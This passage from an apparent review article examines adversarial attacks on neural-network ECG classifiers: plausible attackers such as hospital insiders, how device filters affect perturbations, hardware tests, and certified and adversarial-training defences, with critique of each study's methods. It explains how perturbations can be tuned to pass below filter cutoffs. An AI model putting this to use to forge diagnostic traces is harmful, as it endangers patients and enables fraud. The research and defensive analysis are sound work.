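Finlayson and colleagues proposed that the recorder store a digital fingerprint of each ECG at the moment of capture. The fingerprint would be a hash, a short code that almost certainly changes if any part of the file does, so it would expose later tampering however small the distance. It would not reveal a signal that someone adds before the recorder digitises the ECG, because the hash would then be computed from the altered trace.

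### Who can reach the signal

According to Medical Xpress, Han's team acknowledged that attacking a real device would be difficult because it requires direct access, which a hacker is unlikely to have. Finlayson and colleagues wrote in 2019 that they knew of no sophisticated adversarial attack in health care.

The objection is strong for attacks by outsiders but weaker for attacks by people who already handle the data. A cardiologist, for instance, can alter a trace before submitting it to an insurer. Chen and colleagues give this example, along with a hacker who intercepts recordings sent from a portable device to a cloud service.

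Ono, Sugawara and colleagues (2021), in *Application of Adversarial Examples to Physical ECG Signals*, compare possible attackers by motive and access. Patients have the device but probably don't know the network's parameters. Manufacturers have the most access to the hardware. Insurance companies and pharmacies may have the most to gain but have little access to the device, so a dishonest employee there would need a partner. Ono and colleagues conclude that hospital staff are the most likely attackers, since they maintain the devices and might also learn how the network works.

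The high white-box success rates in earlier sections therefore apply to a well-informed insider. An outsider would have to rely on querying the model or on a perturbation built for another network, which often fails to transfer. But an insider who can edit files also has simpler options, such as splicing in part of another person's ECG.

Deshpande and colleagues trained networks to detect such splices in four-second segments from 54 people. Their hybrid networks averaged 98% accuracy when another person's signal made up a quarter or half of the segment, and over 99.5% when that signal came in many short pieces, which create more joins to detect. Deshpande and colleagues did not test adversarial perturbations, which need not have any joins, so a splice detector might well miss them.

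### What recording equipment removes

A perturbation that enters before or during recording must pass through the device's filters. Breathing and movement make the baseline drift slowly, mains electricity adds a hum at 50 or 60 hertz, and muscle activity adds higher-frequency noise. Kligfield and colleagues put the main frequency of the QRS complex at about 10 hertz and that of the T wave at 1 to 2 hertz. In adults, most diagnostic information lies below 100 hertz.

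The HMP Global Learning Network, a site for clinicians, gives 0.05 hertz as the recommended lower cutoff, or up to 0.67 hertz for digital filters that avoid distorting the timing of the wave's components. GE HealthCare, which makes ECG machines, says the useful range is typically 0.5 to 150 hertz. Researchers' settings vary too. Venton, Harris and colleagues cleaned their recordings with the second set of filter settings below in *Robustness of convolutional neural networks to physiological electrocardiogram noise* (2021).

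| Study | Removes below | Mains filter | Removes above |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chen and colleagues | 0.05 Hz | 50 and 60 Hz | No upper cutoff |
| Venton and colleagues | 0.05 Hz | 49–51 Hz | 150 Hz |
| Deshpande and colleagues | 0.5 Hz | None listed | 100 Hz |
| Ono and colleagues | 0.5 Hz | None listed | 50 Hz |

A change that alternates between +0.1 and −0.1 from one sample to the next has a frequency of half the sampling rate, which is 62.5 hertz at 125 samples per second, 150 hertz at 300 and 250 hertz at 500. A low-pass filter with a 50-hertz cutoff removes the 62.5-hertz change, but one with a 100- or 150-hertz cutoff does not.

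The next table shows the effect of an ideal filter that passes only 0.5 to 50 hertz on the earlier test signals, still at 125 samples per second. Energy is the sum of the squared changes. The offset and the zigzag continue throughout a long recording, while the other three signals occur once. The two distances are for a single 96-sample beat.

| Perturbation | Running-sum Wasserstein | Smoothness | Energy that passes |
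| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| +0.1 at every sample | 466 | 0 | 0% |
| +0.1 for 48 samples, then −0.1 for 48 | 230 | 0.0004 | 91% |
| 0.98 at one sample | 48 | 0.020 | 79% |
| +0.69 and −0.69 at two neighbouring samples | 0.69 | 0.030 | 61% |
| +0.1 and −0.1 at alternate samples | 4.8 | 0.040 | 0% |

The filter removes the offset, which has the smallest smoothness distance, and the zigzag, which has a small Wasserstein distance. The neighbouring pair has the smallest Wasserstein distance and loses about 39% of its energy. It would lose 84% if the filter passed only 1 to 30 hertz. Kligfield and colleagues describe that band as giving a stable trace but distorting it too much for diagnosis.

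An attacker who knows the filter can avoid the frequencies it removes. Minimising the running-sum Wasserstein distance would then favour waves just below the upper cutoff. The sine waves compared earlier, with 2 and 12 cycles per beat, have frequencies of 2.6 and 15.6 hertz. Both pass every filter in the table of settings, and the faster wave's Wasserstein distance is about a sixth of the slower one's.

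The recorder's filter does not protect a file that someone alters afterward, unless the classifier's software filters the signal again. A study of physical attacks should report the distance both before and after filtering. The offset, for example, has an L2 distance of 0.98 per beat before the filter and zero after it.

Recordings also contain noise that filters leave behind. Venton and colleagues added recorded noise from drift, electrode movement and body movement, with a combined strength of roughly 0.3 to 0.6 of the ECG's standard deviation. This lowered the F1 score of a network trained on clean recordings by up to 0.18. Wessell's L2 attacks typically changed each sample by 0.05 to 0.47 standard deviations, which is mostly no larger than this noise. They still fooled the networks on about 90% of beats in most cases. The networks and data differ, but the results suggest that designing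 a change to fool the network matters more than making it large. On a noisy ambulatory recording, a perturbation of that size might also be mistaken for ordinary interference.

### Unknown timing in a simulated attack

Chen and colleagues simulated an attacker who adds a signal while the device is recording, using software because they lacked the equipment for a real test. The attacker doesn't know exactly when the recording starts, has to compute the perturbation from a different recording, and loses any part of it that the device filters out.

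Ten perturbations were computed for each of the twelve pairs of original and target classes, then added to 100 randomly chosen recordings of the original class with 200 random shifts in time. The success rate was between 97.45% and 100% for every pair, and the results were almost the same with two kinds of filter.

To make the perturbations work on unseen recordings, Chen and colleagues required a minimum distance as well as a maximum. The paper gives neither value, and its viewing study included only examples from the ordinary digital attack. The near-perfect success rates may therefore have required changes that a viewer would easily notice. The simulated filters also let through everything above the mains frequencies, so the perturbations might not survive a 50-hertz cutoff.

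The full perturbation lasted 30 seconds. A physical attacker has to be near the victim, and a shorter signal lowers the risk of discovery, so Chen and colleagues also tried durations down to 5 seconds. Shorter perturbations usually succeeded considerably less often. Success fell little or not at all when the target was "other rhythm", a broad class that may be easy to reach, and relatively slowly when the target was atrial fibrillation, possibly because signs of it in one part of a recording are enough to label the whole recording.

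The L-infinity distance does not depend on how long a perturbation lasts. Under a fixed L-infinity limit, cutting the perturbation from 30 to 5 seconds reduces the largest possible L2 distance to 41% of its former value. Neither distance measures the attacker's risk of getting caught, which depends on time spent near the victim.

Unknown timing also rules out shifting a wave in time, the kind of change that best suits the Wasserstein distance. To delay a QRS complex by adding a signal, the attacker has to lower its rising side and raise its falling side at exactly the right moment. At any other moment, the same signal adds a dip and a bump elsewhere in the beat.

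### False beats in a hardware test

Ono and colleagues physically tested an attack on a residual convolutional network that sorts single beats into five classes with 93.4% accuracy. They made one perturbation to imitate premature beats from the heart's upper chambers and another to imitate those from the lower chambers. Each had to work on any class of beat and at any position within the beat. (A journal version appeared in January 2026, according to Waseda University's *A paper got accepted!*.)

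| Imitated beat | L-infinity | L2 | Success in simulation | Extra target beats in hardware, per 40 attempts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Premature, upper chambers | 0.1875 | 1.44 | 65.4% | About 5 |
| Premature, lower chambers | 0.4 | 5.51 | 56.2% | About 3 |

The beats run from 0 to 1, so the perturbations reached 19% and 40% of a beat's full height. The L2 distance cannot exceed √n times the L-infinity distance, where n is the number of samples changed, so the first perturbation must have changed at least 59 samples and the second at least about 190. Chen and colleagues reached higher success rates, but their perturbations covered whole recordings and each had to work on only one original class.

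Ono and colleagues dropped the distance penalty that Chen and colleagues had used and limited only the height of the perturbation. Another program locates the heartbeats before the network classifies anything, and it can mistake a tall perturbation for an extra QRS complex. L-infinity measures the largest change at any point, so it is useful in a fully automatic system for a reason unrelated to human vision.

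The hardware test added the perturbations to a healthy volunteer's ECG during two-minute recordings, ten for each condition. The network labelled about 12 beats per recording as premature beats from the upper chambers without any perturbation, and about 16 with the first perturbation. With the second, it gave about 3 beats that perturbation's target label, compared with none in the control recordings.

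These gains amount to roughly 12% and 8% of the attempts, far below the simulated rates. Ono and colleagues suggest that hardware noise and errors in matching the perturbation's length to the heartbeat may have caused the shortfall. However, the second perturbation also put about 45 beats per recording into wrong classes other than its target, so it would succeed far more often for an attacker who wanted any error than for one who wanted a specific label.

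A few false beats could still matter, because three or four premature beats in a row can signal heart trouble, but Ono and colleagues do not report whether the false beats were consecutive. They concede that the perturbations add prominent noise and that a specialist who looked at the trace would become suspicious. The attack is therefore realistic only if nobody except the attacker looks at the trace.

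### A visible change that resembles disease

Jia and Liao start from the opposite assumption, that a clinician will look, so they designed a change that is visible but medically convincing. In their tests of limits from 0.02 to 0.60 millivolts in five chest leads, the success rate had risen above 90% at 0.2 millivolts, while structural similarity was still above 0.93. This index comes from image research, and identical signals score 1. Jia and Liao chose 0.2 as the best compromise. (Their main results give 82.46% on the source network with apparently the same limits, and the paper does not explain the difference.)

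Jia and Liao's limit is 200 microvolts, twenty times the 10 microvolts they cite as the usual limit for imperceptible changes, which they found too small for an effective universal attack. A change of 200 microvolts shifts the trace by two millimetres on ECG paper at the standard scale, so it is large in L-infinity distance even though the structural similarity remains high. They also report that keeping only frequencies below 5 hertz made the perturbed signals visually indistinguishable from the originals, but they give no success rate for that setting.

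The visible perturbations raised the ST segment and usually produced a diagnosis of heart attack. An altered trace can evidently be believable without being close to the original, since a clinician may accept a large change if it has the shape of a known disease. None of the distances in this comparison measures that resemblance.

The forgery may not be convincing across a whole recording. Jia and Liao add the same waveform to every ECG and describe no step that aligns it with the heartbeats. Heart rates and starting points differ, so the waveform should raise the ST segment in some beats and other parts of the trace in others. A cardiologist might find the inconsistent elevation odd, even if one enlarged beat looks right.

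If the elevation looks real, the correct label may have changed too, and the network's answer would be reasonable for the altered trace. Counting such cases as successful attacks mixes convincing forgeries with errors by the network. Cardiologists could separate the two by diagnosing the altered traces without seeing the originals.

Equipment can produce the same sign. Kligfield and colleagues warn that a traditional analogue filter with a 0.5-hertz cutoff can artificially shift the ST segment. A clinician who suspects this might repeat the recording on another machine, which would expose an altered file or a tampered device.

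## Why a defence built for one distance may fail under another

Recorder filters stop some perturbations by accident, but researchers have also tried to make the classifier itself resistant. The strongest claim made for such a defence is that the predicted class stays the same under every perturbation up to a stated radius in a stated distance. The table shows what a guarantee at a radius of 0.1 in one distance implies for the others, for a 96-sample beat and the running-sum Wasserstein distance.

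| Guarantee at 0.1 in | Implied L-infinity radius | Implied L2 radius | Implied Wasserstein radius |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| L-infinity | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| L2 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.07 |
| Wasserstein | 0.00002 | 0.0002 | 0.1 |

The L-infinity guarantee also holds in full under the L2 and Wasserstein distances, because no single sample can change by more than either distance. The Wasserstein guarantee gives very little protection under the other two. An offset of 0.1 has a Wasserstein distance of 465.6, so the guarantee covers only tiny offsets. None of the three guarantees covers a one-sample delay of the triangular QRS complex, which has an L-infinity distance of 0.6, an L2 distance of 1.9 and a Wasserstein distance of 15. A network may resist attacks that its guarantee doesn't cover, but that needs separate evidence.

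### A certificate for the Wasserstein distance

Wang and colleagues tested their Wasserstein PGD attack against one defence, Wasserstein smoothing, which Levine and Feizi designed for images. It classifies many noisy copies of a beat and averages the scores. The noise is added to the transport plan rather than directly to the samples. For example, noise that moves 0.05 from sample 10 to sample 11 lowers sample 10 by 0.05 and raises sample 11 by the same amount.

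Any perturbation whose changes sum to zero can also be written as a set of such flows between neighbours. The sizes of the flows add up to the perturbation's Wasserstein distance, so the defence only has to withstand a limited total shift in the flows. Laplace noise suits this because a total shift of ζ changes the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most exp(√2·ζ/σ), where σ is the noise's standard deviation.

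Let f_c be the average score for the correct class c. The perturbation can divide f_c by that factor at most, and can multiply the combined score of the other classes, 1 − f_c, by the same factor at most. Class c therefore stays in front if

f_c ≥ exp(2√2·ζ/σ) · (1 − f_c)

With σ = 0.1 and ζ = 0.06, the exponential is about 5.46, so f_c must be at least 0.845. With σ = 0.01 and ζ = 0.01, the exponential is about 16.9, so f_c must be at least 0.944. More noise lowers the score needed for a given radius, but it also makes the beat harder to classify. At σ = 0.1, the noise changes a typical sample by about 0.14 standard deviations.

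The theorem assumes a signal with no negative values and a total of 1. As with the distance itself, negative values are harmless, but perturbations that change the beat's total are a problem. The published attack doesn't rule out such perturbations, and the certificate covers them only if the code also adds noise to a flow past the end of the beat.

### What 100 noisy copies can prove

With σ = 0.01, Wang and colleagues report 100% certified accuracy at radii below 0.01. They define certified accuracy as the share of clean test beats that the smoothed network classifies correctly and certifies. This result is puzzling because the undefended networks were only 83% to 99.3% accurate. Perhaps they counted only beats that the network already classified correctly. Certified accuracy then fell as the radius grew and levelled off above 0.1.

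The condition applies to the true average score, which nobody can compute exactly. Wang and colleagues estimated it from 100 noisy copies and describe no confidence bound. Suppose the correct class scores 1 on 95 copies and 0 on the other five. The average of 0.95 exceeds the threshold of 0.944, but its standard error is 0.022, so the true average could easily be below the threshold.

Even if all 100 copies give the correct class a score of 1, we can be 95% confident only that the true average is above 0.970. That is enough to certify a radius of 0.12 at σ = 0.1, but only 0.012 at σ = 0.01. Certifying a radius of 0.06 at σ = 0.01 would take about 70 million copies, all giving the correct class a score of 1. The certified accuracies at σ = 0.01 are therefore estimates rather than guarantees for radii above 0.012.

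Rounding may also have affected the curve. Neural networks commonly use 32-bit numbers, in which the largest score below 1 certifies a radius of about 0.059 at σ = 0.01. A score that rounds to exactly 1 passes at every radius. Rounding could therefore explain why the curve levels off, and perhaps why the paper gives 0.06 as the greatest certified radius.

Wang and colleagues also applied smoothing, with σ = 0.1, to attacked beats from ECG200 and ECG5000 that had all fooled the undefended network. Smoothing restored some correct labels when the Wasserstein distance was small. The gain shrank as the distance grew and was limited beyond 0.06, although two examples plotted at about that distance look almost unchanged by the attack. When the attack's L-infinity clipping limit was 0.2 instead of 0.1, the gain was very small at every Wasserstein distance.

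Under the printed formula, the clipping limit should hardly matter here, because no sample changes by more than 0.06 in a beat at a Wasserstein distance of 0.06. The attack and the certificate may therefore use different scales. If the attack's code divides the running-sum total by the 96 samples, which is consistent with the paper's other figures, 0.06 in the attack corresponds to 5.8 in the theorem, and the certificate would cover only about a hundredth of the distance the attack uses.

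### Training on one attack and testing with another

In each round, adversarial training alters the training recordings to fool the current network, then trains the network to label them correctly. This provides no certificate of robustness, but Mądry and colleagues made it a standard defence for images.

Jia and Liao found that the benefit of adversarial training depended heavily on the attack used in training. A network trained on PGD examples was 90.2% robust to their smooth universal perturbation, but one trained on the smooth perturbation was only 2.98% robust to PGD, no better than an undefended network (4.1%).

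One reason could be that an L-infinity limit allows every smooth perturbation of the same height. PGD searches for the worst perturbation within that limit, so a network that withstands PGD should withstand the smooth ones too. Training on smooth perturbations doesn't expose the network to fast ones. But this explanation holds only if the PGD training used a limit of at least 0.2 millivolts, the largest change that the smooth perturbation makes. Jia and Liao don't state the training limit, and the PGD example they plot uses 0.01 millivolts.

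The attacks also differed in strength, because only PGD tailors its perturbation to each recording. If Jia and Liao reused the perturbation they had computed on the undefended network, part of the 90.2% reflects its failure to transfer to the defended one. Even without a defence, their convolution-transformer hybrid resisted that perturbation 69% of the time.

"Robustness" here probably means the share of labels that an attack leaves unchanged, not the share that are correct. A third network, trained on both attacks, was also 90.2% robust but only 71.2% accurate on clean recordings, and a network is unlikely to be right more often on attacked recordings than on clean ones. A network that gave every patient the same diagnosis would score 100% on this measure because its labels would never change.

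*Decorrelative network architecture for robust electrocardiogram classification* provides better evidence for half of the asymmetry. Wiedeman and Wang classified the 2017 PhysioNet recordings with groups of three networks. They trained one group further on PGD examples with an L-infinity limit of 10, then attacked it with PGD and with Han and colleagues' smooth attack at equal limits. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

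| Attack limit | Ordinary training, PGD | Ordinary training, smooth attack | PGD training, PGD | PGD training, smooth attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 66.8 | 68.9 | 78.6 | 79.5 |
| 50 | 2.8 | 3.3 | 53.3 | 59.2 |
| 75 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 25.8 | 36.0 |
| 100 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 9.6 | 17.2 |

At every limit, the PGD-trained group was more accurate under the smooth attack than under PGD, as expected from the containment argument. The protection lasted well past the training limit but had mostly disappeared at ten times that limit. Wiedeman and Wang did not train a group on smooth examples, so their results cannot confirm the other half of that argument.

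Chen, Si and colleagues (2024, a different Chen from the one behind the smoothness distance) found a similar pattern on single beats in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of ECG Classification Based on Lipschitz Constraints*. They trained a network on PGD examples with a limit of 0.1. Under PGD, its accuracy was 85.3% at that limit and 23.2% at 0.3, but under the smooth attack at 0.3 it was 78.2%.

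The loss of accuracy on clean recordings varies widely. In Wiedeman and Wang's experiment, PGD training reduced accuracy from 83.8% to 83.4% on the single-lead PhysioNet data, but from 80.3% to 58.4% on the twelve-lead recordings of CPSC2018. They suggest that their networks were too small to learn both the useful features and the robust ones on the harder task. Eriksson, Schön and Ribeiro, in *Transferability and Adversarial Training in Automatic Classification of the Electrocardiogram*, trained networks to detect atrial fibrillation with two different L-infinity limits. Those trained with the larger limit resisted large perturbations better but performed worse on clean ECGs.

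### Five defences against a smooth attack

Jia and Liao's second paper, *CPR*, compares five defences on PTB-XL, all tested with Han and colleagues' smooth attack. The scores are F1 scores.

| Defence | Method | Clean | Attacked |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | – | 0.796 | 0.532 |
| Median smoothing | Filters the signal before classification | 0.796 | 0.541 |
| Randomised smoothing | Averages predictions over noisy copies | 0.802 | 0.632 |
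| CardioDefense | Removes noise before classification | 0.801 | 0.384 |
| CPR | Separates the heartbeat's waves from the background | 0.793 | 0.632 |
| Adversarial training | Trains on the smooth attack itself | 0.795 | 0.712 |

Median smoothing made almost no difference. The gain of 0.009 is far smaller than the standard deviations of about 0.06 that the paper gives for these two rows. A median filter removes isolated spikes, which a smooth perturbation doesn't have.

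Training on the smooth attack worked best and barely reduced performance on clean recordings. Jia and Liao call it an "oracle" because the defender knew which attack would be used. The comparison includes no PGD test, and in their first paper the network trained on smooth perturbations had almost no resistance to PGD. This defence might therefore do badly against an ordinary L-infinity attack.

CardioDefense did worse than no defence, but the result may not apply to the published method of that name. Jia and Liao describe it as a denoiser and credit it to Ahmed and colleagues. Eriksson and colleagues cite a *CardioDefense* paper by Shao and colleagues, whose title describes adversarial distillation training, a different kind of defence.

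Causal physiological representation (CPR) splits a recording into one code for the P, QRS and T waves and another for everything else, so that the diagnosis can be based on the first. Jia and Liao write that CPR matches the certified robustness of randomised smoothing. The two methods had the same F1 score under one attack, but that result does not provide the guarantee that a certificate would. In a separate test of its components, the full version of CPR scored 0.613 instead of 0.632. Without the requirement that the first code stay the same when the background changes, it scored 0.273, well below the undefended network.

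The paper also offers a proof that the first code is unaffected by perturbations that leave the P, QRS and T waves unchanged, but a smooth attack can change those waves. The proof also assumes that the encoder has separate weights for waves and background, whereas a convolutional network applies the same filters to both.

### Attacks that take the defence into account

A defence can look strong because the attack wasn't designed to counter it. An attacker who knows about randomised smoothing can average gradients over noisy copies of the signal, and one who knows about a filter can include it when calculating the attack. The *CPR* comparison describes no such changes and gives no attack strength for its main results. The smoothing experiment by Wang and colleagues has a similar weakness, because it tested beats that had already fooled the undefended network. Attacking the smoothed network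 directly might have reduced the gain even further.

Wiedeman and Wang adapted their attacks by using the gradient of a different network in the group at each step, so the final perturbation was based on all three. Their results for PGD training are therefore more convincing than results from an attack built for another network.

An attack that computes gradients through the defence can still miss perturbations that would fool the classifier. In the CPSC2018 results of Chen, Si and colleagues, PGD with a limit of 0.01 left accuracy at 84.9%, the same as on clean recordings. A version of the sign attack with momentum, which keeps part of the direction of earlier steps, reduced accuracy to 61.3% within the same limit, so PGD had missed successful perturbations for at least 23% of the recordings. Under the smooth attack, accuracy rose slightly as the limit grew, to 86.4% at 0.1, a sign that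 this attack wasn't working either.

The network's design may be the cause. Each unit in its final layers outputs the largest difference between its inputs and a stored pattern, so its gradient usually depends on just one input. Carlini and Wagner met the same difficulty when they penalised the largest change. A defence that makes gradients less useful can raise the measured accuracy without removing the perturbations that fool the network.

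### Training on realistic variation

Another approach is to train only on changes that could occur in a real ECG. In *Robust AI-ECG for Predicting Left Ventricular Systolic Dysfunction*, Yang and colleagues trained a ResNet to detect weak pumping of the heart's left ventricle in children. The attack changed an encoded version of each ECG, which a decoder then turned back into a trace. The L-infinity limit of 0.5 applied to this encoding, so it did not directly limit the change in the trace. In each round, they attacked only the 30% of recordings the network was least certain about.

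They measured performance with AUROC, the chance that the network ranks a random patient with the condition above a random patient without it. With a tenth of the training data, AUROC for severe dysfunction in patients with pacemakers rose from 0.59 to 0.67, close to the 0.69 of a network trained normally on all the data. Making the changes directly in the ECG signal gave 0.63, so the more realistic changes seem to have helped.

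All these results are for unaltered ECGs. They show that the method helps a network learn from few recordings, but Yang and colleagues report no test under attack. The decoder probably produces few fast zigzags or square waves, so they would rarely appear in training. If the network behaves like the one Jia and Liao trained on smooth changes, PGD could still fool it.

Training perturbations don't have to be realistic to improve results on clean data. Eriksson and colleagues trained a network on PTB-XL with ordinary L-infinity perturbations, then retrained it on a small part of CODE-15%, a Brazilian collection. With perturbations limited to 0.01 in the first stage, the area under the precision-recall curve for detecting atrial fibrillation in the Brazilian recordings rose from 0.685 to 0.732. A limit of 0.05 gave more protection against large perturbations but no improvement on the new recordings,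 where the area was 0.684.
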